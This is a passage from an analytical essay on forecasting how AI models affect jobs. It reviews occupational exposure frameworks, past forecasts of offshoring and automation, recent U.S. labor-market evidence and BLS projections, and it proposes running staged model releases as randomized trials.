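OpenAI has tried to add some of the missing steps between exposure and a jobs forecast. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, rates 921 American occupations by exposure, human necessity and elasticity of demand. Human necessity means a job still needs a person for physical, legal or personal reasons. For example, court reporters have high exposure, but in most places the law requires a person to certify the transcript. For elasticity, Richmond had a version of GPT-5.4 estimate how much more customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%.

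Richmond also compared the time that workers spend on exposed tasks with the part of it that already shows up in ChatGPT use.

| Group | Main reason | Share of jobs | Work time exposed | Exposed time seen in ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | High exposure, weak need for a person, too little growth in demand | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganize | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little growth in demand | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
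| Grow with AI | High exposure, demand may grow enough | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | No clear outcome in the near term | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) puts data-entry clerks and telemarketers in the first group, lawyers and teachers in the second, tutors in the third and electricians in the fourth. OpenAI stresses that these groupings are not forecasts of job losses. A data-entry clerk may keep the job for years, while some lawyers may lose theirs if each lawyer can handle more cases and clients don't bring enough new ones.

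The framework clearly improves on exposure alone, but its estimates of demand are weak. Richmond acknowledges that they are a language model's rough approximations. For teachers, the estimated elasticity ranges from 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin found 0.72. Richmond calls the estimates largely consistent with the literature, but in the simple model, a 25% saving in labor would cut teaching jobs by 15% to 18% with the language model's figures and by 8% with the Wisconsin figure. The groups are also less settled than the percentages suggest. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should place them among the jobs that grow, but OpenAI's shorter article uses them as an example of jobs that reorganize.

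Richmond treats the heavy use of ChatGPT in high-risk jobs as support for the framework. But use is almost as high in the jobs that should grow, at 22.7% compared with 23.8% in the high-risk jobs. The usage data therefore show where AI is useful but are little help in predicting whether employment will rise or fall.

Unemployment data don't support the framework yet either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.6 percentage points in the group with less immediate change and by 0.3 points in each of the others. This is only weak evidence against the framework, because many other things affect unemployment. The comparison also misses graduates who can't find a first job, because Richmond assigned unemployed people to groups by their most recent occupation.

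### A forecast for Tern

An assessor can combine these steps into a rough forecast. Tern saves 24% of agents' time in daily use, compared with existing software. If half of all call centers adopt it within a year, the average saving is 12%. At an elasticity of 0.5, employment would then be about 6% lower than without Tern.

But if 80% of call centers adopt Tern and the elasticity is only 0.25, employment would be about 15% lower. If the elasticity is 1, employment would not change, no matter how many call centers adopt it. The range from zero to 15% comes entirely from uncertainty about adoption and demand, and more tests of Tern's abilities would not narrow it.

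Customer preferences add to the uncertainty. Richmond notes that AI may already be able to do nearly all the tasks of a remote customer service representative, but that many people still prefer to talk to a person. The framework's strict measure of human necessity leaves that preference out. Call centers that install Tern might therefore have to keep more agents than they planned.

Averages can also hide what matters most to a particular worker. A 6% fall could mean a few unfilled posts at every call center or the closure of a town's only call center. Lee points out that firms with the same technology can get very different results because their managers, data and computer systems differ.

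### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing the forecast could change the result, for example if managers treat 6% as a target for cutting staff. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem invalidated economic forecasts in general, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023). Later scholars replied that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect in advance.

Suppose call-center employment would fall by 6% if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point of decline in a published forecast leads managers to cut employment by another 0.2 points. A forecast of 6% would then be too low, because employment would fall by 7.2%, while a forecast of 7.5% would be correct, because 6 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 7.5.

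Publishing a forecast can also help prevent what it predicts, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers to another road. If each percentage point of forecast job loss instead led employers and local agencies to save 0.2 points' worth of jobs, the correct forecast would be 5%, because 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 5. An assessor who doesn't know which reaction will be stronger can't choose between 5% and 7.5%.

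*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can efficiently find predictions that stay statistically accurate while influencing events, but warns that such predictions are not always desirable. For example, the forecast of 7.5% is accurate, but a fifth of the job losses happen only because someone published it.

People already act on what they hear about AI and jobs. In a survey cited by The MIT Press Reader's *America's Workforce Desperately Needs a Data Overhaul*, 64% of students graduating in 2027 said AI had influenced their academic plans. If a forecast of job losses in accounting leads too many students to avoid the field, firms may be short of accountants a few years later, and the forecast will turn out to be wrong.

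Some economists would conclude that nobody should make such forecasts and that markets should be left to adjust. Lee replies that markets depend on forecasts too, because firms use them to decide whether to invest and workers use them to decide whether to retrain, and that without careful forecasts they will rely on sensational ones. This is a good argument for publishing a forecast with its full range, but a much weaker one for publishing a single number.

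### What one more model adds

Unlike Tern in this example, most new models are not well ahead of their competitors. Suppose existing models already save 20% of the labor time per unit, and a new one saves 25%. The new model cuts labor per unit from 0.80 to 0.75 of the original amount, a reduction of 6.25%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the release lowers employment by about 3%.

In an occupation that had 100,000 workers before AI, existing models would reduce employment to about 89,400, and the new model would reduce it to about 86,600. If the developer attributed a 13% loss to its new model, most of that loss would have happened without it.

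The marginal effect shrinks further if a rival is only a few months behind. If an equally good model comes out four months later, the release only makes about 2,800 job losses happen four months sooner, which adds up to a little over 900 years of lost work. The true figure would probably be lower, because many firms need more than four months to choose and install new software.

An experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) helps estimate the effect of a short lead over rivals. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 models or without AI. Each year of model progress reduced the time people took by 8%. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead would save its users about 2% of their time. With an elasticity of 0.5, this would mean about 1% fewer jobs until rivals caught up. Better models did not improve the quality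 of what people produced with them, although the models' unaided work improved. The participants used ordinary chat windows, so the results may understate the effect of agents.

However, a small improvement in AI can occasionally have a large effect. Demirer and colleagues show that better AI may change little until it is reliable enough to take over a whole chain of steps. Suppose a person can either write a report by hand in ten steps of ten minutes each, or have AI do all ten steps and then spend 40 minutes checking the result, starting again if anything is wrong. Using AI saves time on average only if it gets all ten steps right often enough.

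A firm might need about 100 minutes to write a report by hand, or 40 minutes to check each attempt by an AI that works in ten steps. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, 35% of its reports are good. The firm then spends an average of about 115 minutes checking for each good report, so it is better off writing the report by hand. At 95% per step, 60% of the reports are good, and the average falls to 67 minutes. Improving from 85% to 90% per step saves no time, because the firm would still do the work by hand, while improving from 90% to 95% saves a third of the time. The first model accurate enough to save time could displace many more people than one would expect from its benchmark scores, at least until rival models reach that accuracy too.

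### A model, a generation or the whole industry

Small effects from individual releases can add up to a large one. Suppose ten releases in a row each cut labor per unit by 6.25%. At an elasticity of 0.5, each would lower employment by about 3%, below the 5% limit in the earlier example of a gate. Together they would lower employment by 28%.

Competition also makes it hard to attribute job losses to a single model. If two companies release equally good models on the same day, each can truthfully claim that its own release changed nothing, because the other model would have had the same effect. An assessor who looked at each release separately would attribute no job losses to either, even if the two models together caused some.

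Assessing a whole generation of models avoids some of these difficulties. In an earlier experiment with translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) found that a 70-fold increase in training compute, the typical difference between one numbered GPT model and the next, reduced the time per task by 22.7%. In the simple model, that would mean 12% fewer jobs at an elasticity of 0.5. An effect of that size is worth forecasting, and forecasters would not have to work out which company caused it. But developers now release several versions a year, so it is hard to say when a new generation begins.

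The whole industry is usually the best unit for an employment forecast, because employers often use several models and payroll records don't show which ones were used for the work.

An independent body could make that forecast and revise it when a developer's tests show that a new model is far better than existing ones. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organizations determine how fast change happens, the body should revise the forecast even more readily when firms change how they use AI. A jobs forecast for a single model would make sense mainly for a product like Tern, which is well ahead of its rivals and does the work of one occupation.

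## How past job forecasts turned out

Economists have often forecast how offshoring, automation and trade would affect jobs, as an independent body might do for AI. Enough years have passed to show that some expected far too much damage and others far too little.

### Jobs that could move abroad

In 2007 the Princeton economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were at high risk of moving abroad. He scored hundreds of occupations from 0 to 100, based on whether the work had to happen in a particular place and whether its quality would suffer at a distance. Data entry can easily move, for example, while cleaning a building has to be done on site. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, which used a household survey and professional coders, also put the share at roughly 25% on every measure.

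Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's offshorability scores with about a decade of employment growth in 414 occupations. The most offshorable occupations grew neither faster nor slower than the least offshorable. The New York Times, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), reported that of 26 "highly offshorable" occupations, 15 added jobs and 11 lost them, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. Occupations in the next category down gained more than 1.5 million.

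Blinder was largely right about which work could be done from elsewhere. Ozimek found that working from home had grown most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores, so American firms had used the technology to hire Americans who worked remotely. Remote work explains only part of the forecast's error, however. The share of people working at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, far below the quarter of all jobs that could have moved abroad. Most of those jobs were apparently still done in the office.

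Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that benefits from remote work. The comparison also doesn't rule out that offshoring eliminated jobs. Demand for programmers might have grown so quickly that their number rose even as firms sent some of the work to India. But Blinder's scores would not have helped someone choosing a career in 2007 to predict which occupations would grow.

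### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the best-known forecast of automation. They classified 47% of American jobs as at high risk, over "perhaps a decade or two". Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, describe how they arrived at the figure:

1. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning experts looked at descriptions of 70 occupations and judged 37 of them fully automatable.
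2. A statistical model related those judgments to nine characteristics of each job, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity.
3. The model then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation with a probability of at least 0.7 as high risk.

The share of jobs counted as high risk depends heavily on the cut-off chosen in the last step. It would have been 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9.

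Coelli and Borland checked Frey and Osborne's probabilities against employment from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% and the others by about 10.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The full set of probabilities predicted growth somewhat better, with higher-probability occupations tending to grow more slowly. But this was mostly because many of those occupations were routine office and sales jobs, which grew by about 1% while other groups grew by 11% or 12%. Economists had been sorting jobs into routine and non-routine work since 2003, and once Coelli and Borland accounted for that distinction, the probabilities added no reliable information about growth.

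Some of the model's forecasts were far off. It rated personal care aides as high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years. It could not account for an aging population that needs more care. It also treated each occupation as a unit that either survives or disappears, although people with the same job title do different work.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they were estimating what technology could replace, and they did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost. Five years is also much shorter than the decade or two they had in mind. One of Coelli and Borland's criticisms is weaker now. They found it hard to see how accountants could be considered automatable, because the job requires interpreting financial information. Language models now do a good deal of that, though not always well.

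A forecast widely read as "half of all jobs will disappear" would need an extraordinary change in the labor market to come true. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) points out that losing 47% of jobs in 20 years means losing about a quarter every decade. According to BLS, the occupations that shrank at least that fast between 1999 and 2018 accounted for only 9% of jobs in 1999.

### China joins the World Trade Organization

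The forecasts of Chinese trade erred in the other direction. In 1999 the US International Trade Commission modeled the tariff cuts China had offered in order to join the World Trade Organization, and expected them to raise American imports from China by less than a tenth. China joined in 2001, and those imports rose from about $80 billion in 1999 to more than $320 billion in 2007.

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues later estimated, in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), that Chinese competition reduced US employment by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. Chinese exports would have grown a great deal even without membership, so this estimate doesn't directly test the commission's forecast. Economists still disagree about the number of jobs lost, as Anthropic notes in its study of AI and employment.

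The commission's main mistake was probably to look only at tariffs. American tariffs on Chinese goods were already low, but Congress had to renew the low rates each year and could have let them rise sharply. When China joined the World Trade Organization, the low rates became permanent. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott argued in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016) that this made it safer for companies to build their supply chains around Chinese factories, and that the industries where tariffs could have risen most lost the most jobs. Economists of the time also tended to assume in their trade models that displaced workers would soon find other work.

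AI forecasters could easily repeat this mistake by focusing on a model's test scores, which they can measure as the commission could measure tariffs, and overlooking a change that gives firms the confidence to reorganize. So although Blinder's warning and Frey and Osborne's looked exaggerated after several years, an assessor can't apply the same large discount to every alarming forecast.

### Official projections

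For decades, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has projected employment in hundreds of occupations ten years ahead. Unlike most forecasters, it later checks the accuracy of its projections. They take into account how each industry will grow and how the jobs it needs will change.

BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 reports that the agency correctly predicted growth or decline for 86% of occupational groups. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82% of the time, since 18 of the 22 major groups grew. Most occupations grow because the population does. BLS expected occupations to grow by 6.5% on average, but they grew by 12.9%. It attributes the difference to the recoveries after the financial crisis and the pandemic.

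In an earlier round, for 2008 to 2018, BLS projected average growth of 10.1%, but actual growth was only 6.7% because the economy took unusually long to recover from the recession. BLS correctly identified the occupations that would grow faster than the economy as a whole only 52% of the time, little better than chance, even though a forecast can be wrong about overall growth and still be right about which occupations will do relatively well.

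Another test is whether the projections beat a simple rule. BLS compares its projections with a rule that keeps every occupation's share of total employment the same. For 2014 to 2024, BLS's errors for detailed occupations were about 7% smaller than the rule's, and its projections were closer for 475 of 820 occupations. In a 2025 study, Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, used a tougher rule that assumes each occupation continues on its past trend. According to Anthropic, the official forecasts got the direction right but added little to this extrapolation.

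*The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) reviewed 50 years of changes in method at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). It found that the bureau had projected broad trends fairly accurately, but that its accuracy had not improved over time. Carey and Kasunic (1982) reviewed the projections for 1980 and found that cashiers and bank tellers had gained many more jobs than BLS projected, at a time when people were talking about a coming "cashless society". Projections for single occupations were less accurate than those for large groups.

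BLS has consistent data, economists who study each occupation, and no product to sell. An assessor forecasting the effect of a new AI model would have the same problems with much less evidence, since past trends contain no information about a model that doesn't exist yet.

### What has happened to jobs since ChatGPT

The clearest sign that AI may be affecting employment is among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026. They found no widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

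The 19% is the gap that opened between young people's employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If their employment had risen by 10% in less exposed occupations, for example, a 19% gap would mean that it had fallen by about 11% in exposed ones. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer beginners, which a count of layoffs would miss.

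The gap has grown from about 15% in July 2025. It is still a comparison of two groups and does not prove that AI caused the difference. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, lists the qualifications in the new version. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the payroll data than in some national surveys. Part of it began before generative AI was widespread. The results also depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. This last point matters because in November 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported a relative decline of 16% after allowing for such changes, which had been some of the best evidence against blaming the gap on struggling companies. They had also found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and was concentrated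 in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it.

Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with unemployment among the 30% who have none. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that newer data still showed no rise in the exposed group's unemployment relative to the unexposed group's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

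Anthropic found a possible effect on hiring. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in a highly exposed occupation in a given month. The result is barely statistically significant, and people over 25 had no such decline. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. Survey respondents also sometimes describe the same job differently from one month to the next, which can look like a change of job.

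Other researchers have looked for larger changes and not found them. The Budget Lab at Yale checked for shifts in the mix of occupations, which it expected to see if AI were restructuring the economy. Anthropic reports that the lab had found nothing remarkable by October 2025. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. The estimate is unusually precise, but they surveyed people who already had jobs, in 2023 and 2024, before firms could use AI agents for long pieces of work.

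*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. It covered June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were entering the job market. One might expect a rise if AI is keeping young people out of exposed occupations. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this wider measure had not risen significantly either.

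Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a junior programming job may work in a shop instead, so employment in programming falls without unemployment rising. The harm would then be lower pay and a worse start to a career.

### How large an effect has to be before anyone can see it

A national survey covers only a sample of workers, so its figures vary a little by chance. Anthropic estimates that its comparison could detect a gap of about one percentage point between the two groups' unemployment rates. A quarter of the American labor force is about 42 million people, and one percent of them is more than 400,000. AI could therefore have put 300,000 of them out of work without the losses showing clearly in these figures.

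The effect of Tern, the invented call-center model, would be well below that limit. The United States had about 3 million customer service representatives in 2019. If Tern eliminated 6% of their jobs and none of the displaced workers found other work, 180,000 more people would be unemployed, raising unemployment in the exposed group by about 0.4 percentage points. Tern's release would be a disaster for some towns, but economists using this method couldn't say with confidence that it had any effect. Most new models would add less to unemployment than Tern.

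A very large effect would be obvious. Anthropic calculates that if everyone in the most exposed 10% of jobs were laid off, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate from 4% to 13%. Its method should also detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled the rate in that quarter from 3% to 6%. The method is weakest for effects of about 100,000 to 400,000 jobs, and a forecast for one strong model might well fall in that range.

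Comparing two groups has other weaknesses. Displaced office workers may compete for restaurant jobs and push other people out of work. Unemployment would then rise in both groups, and the gap between them would understate the damage. The groups also differ in ways unrelated to AI. The exposed workers earn 47% more on average, and during the pandemic their unemployment rose much less because fewer of them worked in person. A downturn in finance or software could be mistaken for an effect of AI, and a downturn in restaurants could hide a real effect.

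Payroll records cover far more people than surveys do, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could study a narrow age group month by month. But the firms that use one payroll company aren't a random sample of employers. The best way to detect the effect of a single release would be to compare call centers that adopted Tern with similar ones that didn't over time, which requires knowing who Tern's customers are.

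### Counting layoffs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. Even if all 208,000 people had held highly exposed jobs and were still unemployed, Anthropic's comparison would not reliably have detected the job losses.

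Workers' answers suggest far more job losses to AI than employers report. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in summer 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That is fewer than 40 people, but if they are typical, about 5 million Americans have lost a job to AI, more than 20 times the employers' figure. Employers have reasons to misstate AI's role, and workers may blame AI for dismissals that had other causes.

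More of Dixon's respondents reported gains than losses. About 6% said they had got a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. These answers are no more reliable than their other answers, and one person's promotion does not compensate a colleague who loses a job.

The national unemployment rate can be measured without deciding whether AI caused particular job losses. It was 4.2% in June 2026 and 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). A rate that low is hard to reconcile with mass displacement so far. But the number of jobs fell slightly in November, and hiring had stalled. The rate can stay low in those conditions if people who can't find work stop looking.

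### Warnings about later models

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. McCrory's findings are evidence that AI was not yet replacing office workers wholesale by mid-2026. But Amodei's five-year period runs until May 2030, so the findings do not yet contradict his warning, contrary to the headline of Lichtenberg's article.

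Suppose someone who heard the warning gave it a 50% chance of coming true, at a time equally likely to be anywhere between May 2026 and May 2030. By November 2026, an eighth of that period had passed without a rise in unemployment, so the chance should fall to about 47%. It should fall further if they expected unemployment to climb gradually, since the first signs ought to be visible by now. Still, people have little reason yet to change the view of the warning they held in 2025, whether they found it plausible or absurd.

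The evidence does little to show whether newer models will displace workers, because it covers older models and the firms that had adopted them. A later model reliable enough to take over a whole chain of steps could displace many people even if its predecessor displaced nobody. Employment data from the predecessor's years would not show whether such a model was about to appear.

The 19% gap among young workers doesn't confirm the warning either. It could spread to older workers as models improve, stop growing once firms have automated the simplest junior tasks, or turn out to have other causes.

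Amodei said that AI "could" do this and gave no probability, so his warning wouldn't strictly be proved wrong even if it hasn't happened by 2030. Both he and McCrory could turn out to be right, but McCrory's forecast is easier to check. He does not expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment by July 2027.

### Tests of forecasting skill

A fair test of a forecasting method uses outcomes that nobody knew at the time of the forecast. Few studies of AI and jobs meet this standard.

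Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested a decade's worth of exposure scores, including Frey and Osborne's and the task rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*. They used unemployment insurance records from every American state for 2010 to 2020 to calculate how likely workers in each occupational group were to be receiving benefits. No single score was a good predictor of that likelihood. A combination of scores did much better, explaining 18% of the variation beyond what education, skills, season and region explained.

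This is a good argument against relying on one score, but it doesn't show that the combination can forecast, because the researchers fitted it to past events. The rubric rates what language models can do, while the unemployment data stop in 2020, before firms used such models. If the rubric helped explain unemployment in those years, it must have been reflecting some other feature of office work.

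Frank and colleagues also show why it matters which outcome a forecast predicts. In Nebraska, employment in computer and mathematical jobs rose, but so did the risk of unemployment for workers in those jobs. This can happen when firms replace some workers with others who know the new technology. Forecasts of rising employment and of more people losing their jobs would both have been right.

In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the number of job postings on the website Indeed in 55 sectors from 2020 to 2023, and asked them to predict the numbers for 2024 and 2025. The models' training data ended in late 2023, so they could not have memorized the answers. The researchers compared the models' predictions with those of a moving average, which predicts that the next figure will equal the average of the last three.

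| Forecast | Typical error, moving average | Typical error, best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter by quarter | 23 points | 35 points |
| Year by year | 39 points | 26 points |

The errors are root mean square errors, calculated from the averages in the study and measured in points of an index that compares job postings with their February 2020 level. In the quarterly test, a rule simple enough to apply by hand was more accurate than all three language models. The models were more accurate in the yearly test, but the baseline there was probably weak, since an average of the previous three years includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 and is bound to be too high after the boom ends.

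Osborn and colleagues also told the models to answer as different kinds of expert. On the Indeed data, a model playing a human resources manager was more accurate than one playing an AI specialist. When the researchers asked for growth rates instead of levels, some forecasts became absurdly large. GPT-4o-mini and the two Llama models they tested are now very old, and current models would probably do better. But job postings depend on interest rates and much else, so even perfect predictions of them would not show that a model could isolate the effect of AI, let alone of one release.

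### Ranking, direction, size and date

A forecast of job losses usually combines several claims: which occupations will be worst affected, whether employment in them will fall, by how much, and when. Past forecasts have been much more accurate on some of these claims than on others.

Rankings have done best when they were broad. Routine office and sales work did grow more slowly than other work after 2013, and an assessor can reasonably say it's more at risk than nursing. Agreement between rankings is weaker support than it may seem, because they are views about the future and could be wrong together. Anthropic found that for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, BLS projects 0.6 points less growth from 2024 to 2034, and regards this as some validation of its measure. At that rate, BLS would expect programmers, with 75% exposure, to grow only 4.5 points less over a decade than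 workers with none.

For most occupations, it is easy to predict whether employment will grow or shrink, but it is hard for those considered at risk from automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) listed 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had cited as at risk, and gives projected and actual growth from 2008 to 2018 for 26 of them. Twelve of the 26 shrank, some only slightly. BLS had predicted a decline in only four of those twelve, and had also predicted declines in two occupations that grew.

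The size of the change has been harder still.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8% | −21% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| All the occupations together | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The projected total was almost exactly right because the errors canceled out, so a good forecast for the whole economy doesn't imply good forecasts for its parts. BLS changed some of its job categories during the decade, which may account for part of the errors. Still, the actual change was larger than the projected one in all five rows, and Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, similarly estimates that BLS has understated shifts in the mix of jobs by a factor of two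 to three. The writers on automation did no better, having named both telemarketers and translators as examples of jobs at risk.

Job forecasts have been least reliable about timing, partly because forecasters avoid giving specific dates. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" could mean ten years or twenty, and Amodei's one to five years covers several generations of models. These ranges are too wide to help a displaced worker decide whether to retrain this year or a state agency plan its annual budget.

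An assessor could at least make forecasts that other people can score. Lee argues that forecasters should specify the outcome, the group of workers and the time period. For Tern, the assessor might forecast the number of customer service representatives in the United States in December 2027, compared with the existing trend, and give a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the true figure. One forecast would prove little, since it could be right by luck. After 20 or 30, anyone could check how often the true figure fell within the range, and whether the assessor had done better than someone who just extended the trend.

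## Staged release as a way to measure effects early

Nobody can check a forecast of the number of customer service representatives in December 2027 until then. If a developer releases a model to one group of customers at a time, analysts can get some evidence sooner by comparing firms that have the model with similar firms that are still waiting for it. Developers already release many models in stages, though for reasons unrelated to jobs.

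### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. The company feared misuse, so between February and November it published four versions of increasing size, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. It hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). When the largest version came out, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could build such a model themselves. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual process but doubted it needed so much fanfare, MIT Technology Review reported. No one can tell from this whether staging helped, because a harmless model released all at once would also have produced no strong evidence of misuse.

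OpenAI staged GPT-2 mainly by size, and everyone except a few research partners got each version on the same day. Developers now more often stage by customer, so some firms have a model while others do not, which allows the comparison an experiment needs. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). Such feedback might show that a model misreads invoices, but measuring its effect on staffing requires a comparison with similar firms still using the older model.

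Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model only to selected partners, so that the software industry would have time to prepare for the model's hacking skills (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 more organizations, in over 15 countries.

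GPT-5.6 Sol had a much shorter first stage. OpenAI gave it to about 20 partners on 26 June. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) says the US government approved each partner individually, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse without hindering ordinary work. It objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default. General release began on 9 July, Quartz reported, so the restricted stage lasted 13 days.

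Sometimes the restricted stage doesn't end. In November 2026 Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organizations. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards that limit risky work, so an insurer without access to Mythos can use Fable to process the same claims. Comparing firms that have Mythos with firms that don't would show something about the effects on cybersecurity and biology, but very little about the effects on office jobs.

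### Turning the queue into an experiment

Manning proposes using staged releases to estimate a model's effects on productivity and the demand for labor. Researchers could instead set up long trials inside individual firms, but these are expensive and require complicated negotiations with each one. Manning sees no strong reason at present to stage a release purely for economic research, and suggests using stages that developers have already planned for other purposes.

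The main difficulty is that firms with early access usually differ from other firms, so comparing the two groups can be badly misleading. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 large firms. When they simply compared adopters with non-adopters before and after the release of ChatGPT, technical hiring at the adopters appeared to fall by 10.1%, while their technical headcount appeared to rise by 6.7%. The same firms could therefore be used to argue that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them. Much of the pattern came from the boom of 2021, when the future adopters had hired unusually fast.

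A lottery would solve this problem. Tern's developer would invite call centers to apply for early access, on condition that they share payroll records whether or not they win. Analysts would group the applicants by size and type of business and pick winners at random within each group. The winners would get Tern in January and the others in July. Any difference that emerged between winners and losers would come from Tern or from chance, and statisticians can estimate the role of chance.

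Before the draw, the analysts should publish a list of the outcomes they will measure. If they check 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect one to look like an effect even if Tern does nothing. They should also compare all the winners, including those that never install Tern, with all the losers, because the firms that choose to use it may again be the fast-growing ones.

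Someone other than the developer should run the lottery and analyze the results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing access. A call center that found Tern useless would need the same protection.

The July date should be fixed too. Otherwise, the analysts could stop when the numbers suited them, or officials could keep extending the trial until it became a ban. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block models only for four safety risks, and handling job losses through better measurement and support for workers. A trial with a fixed end is compatible with that position, since Tern comes out in July whatever the results.

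### How many firms a trial needs

Even a perfect lottery can miss a real effect if too few firms take part, because employment at any firm goes up and down for many other reasons. The number of firms needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of employment growth across firms, and d is the effect the analysts want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Assuming s is 20 percentage points, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 1,570 firms in each group, or 3,140 in total.

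Recent early-access programs were far smaller. The table shows the effects each could have detected if the developer had split its partners into two equal groups by lottery and made one group wait for access.

| Program | Firms in each group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, about 20 partners | 10 | 25 points |
| Mythos Preview, first 50 or so | 25 | 16 points |
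| GPT-5.5, nearly 200 partners | 100 | 8 points |
| A trial designed for small effects | 1,570 | 2 points |

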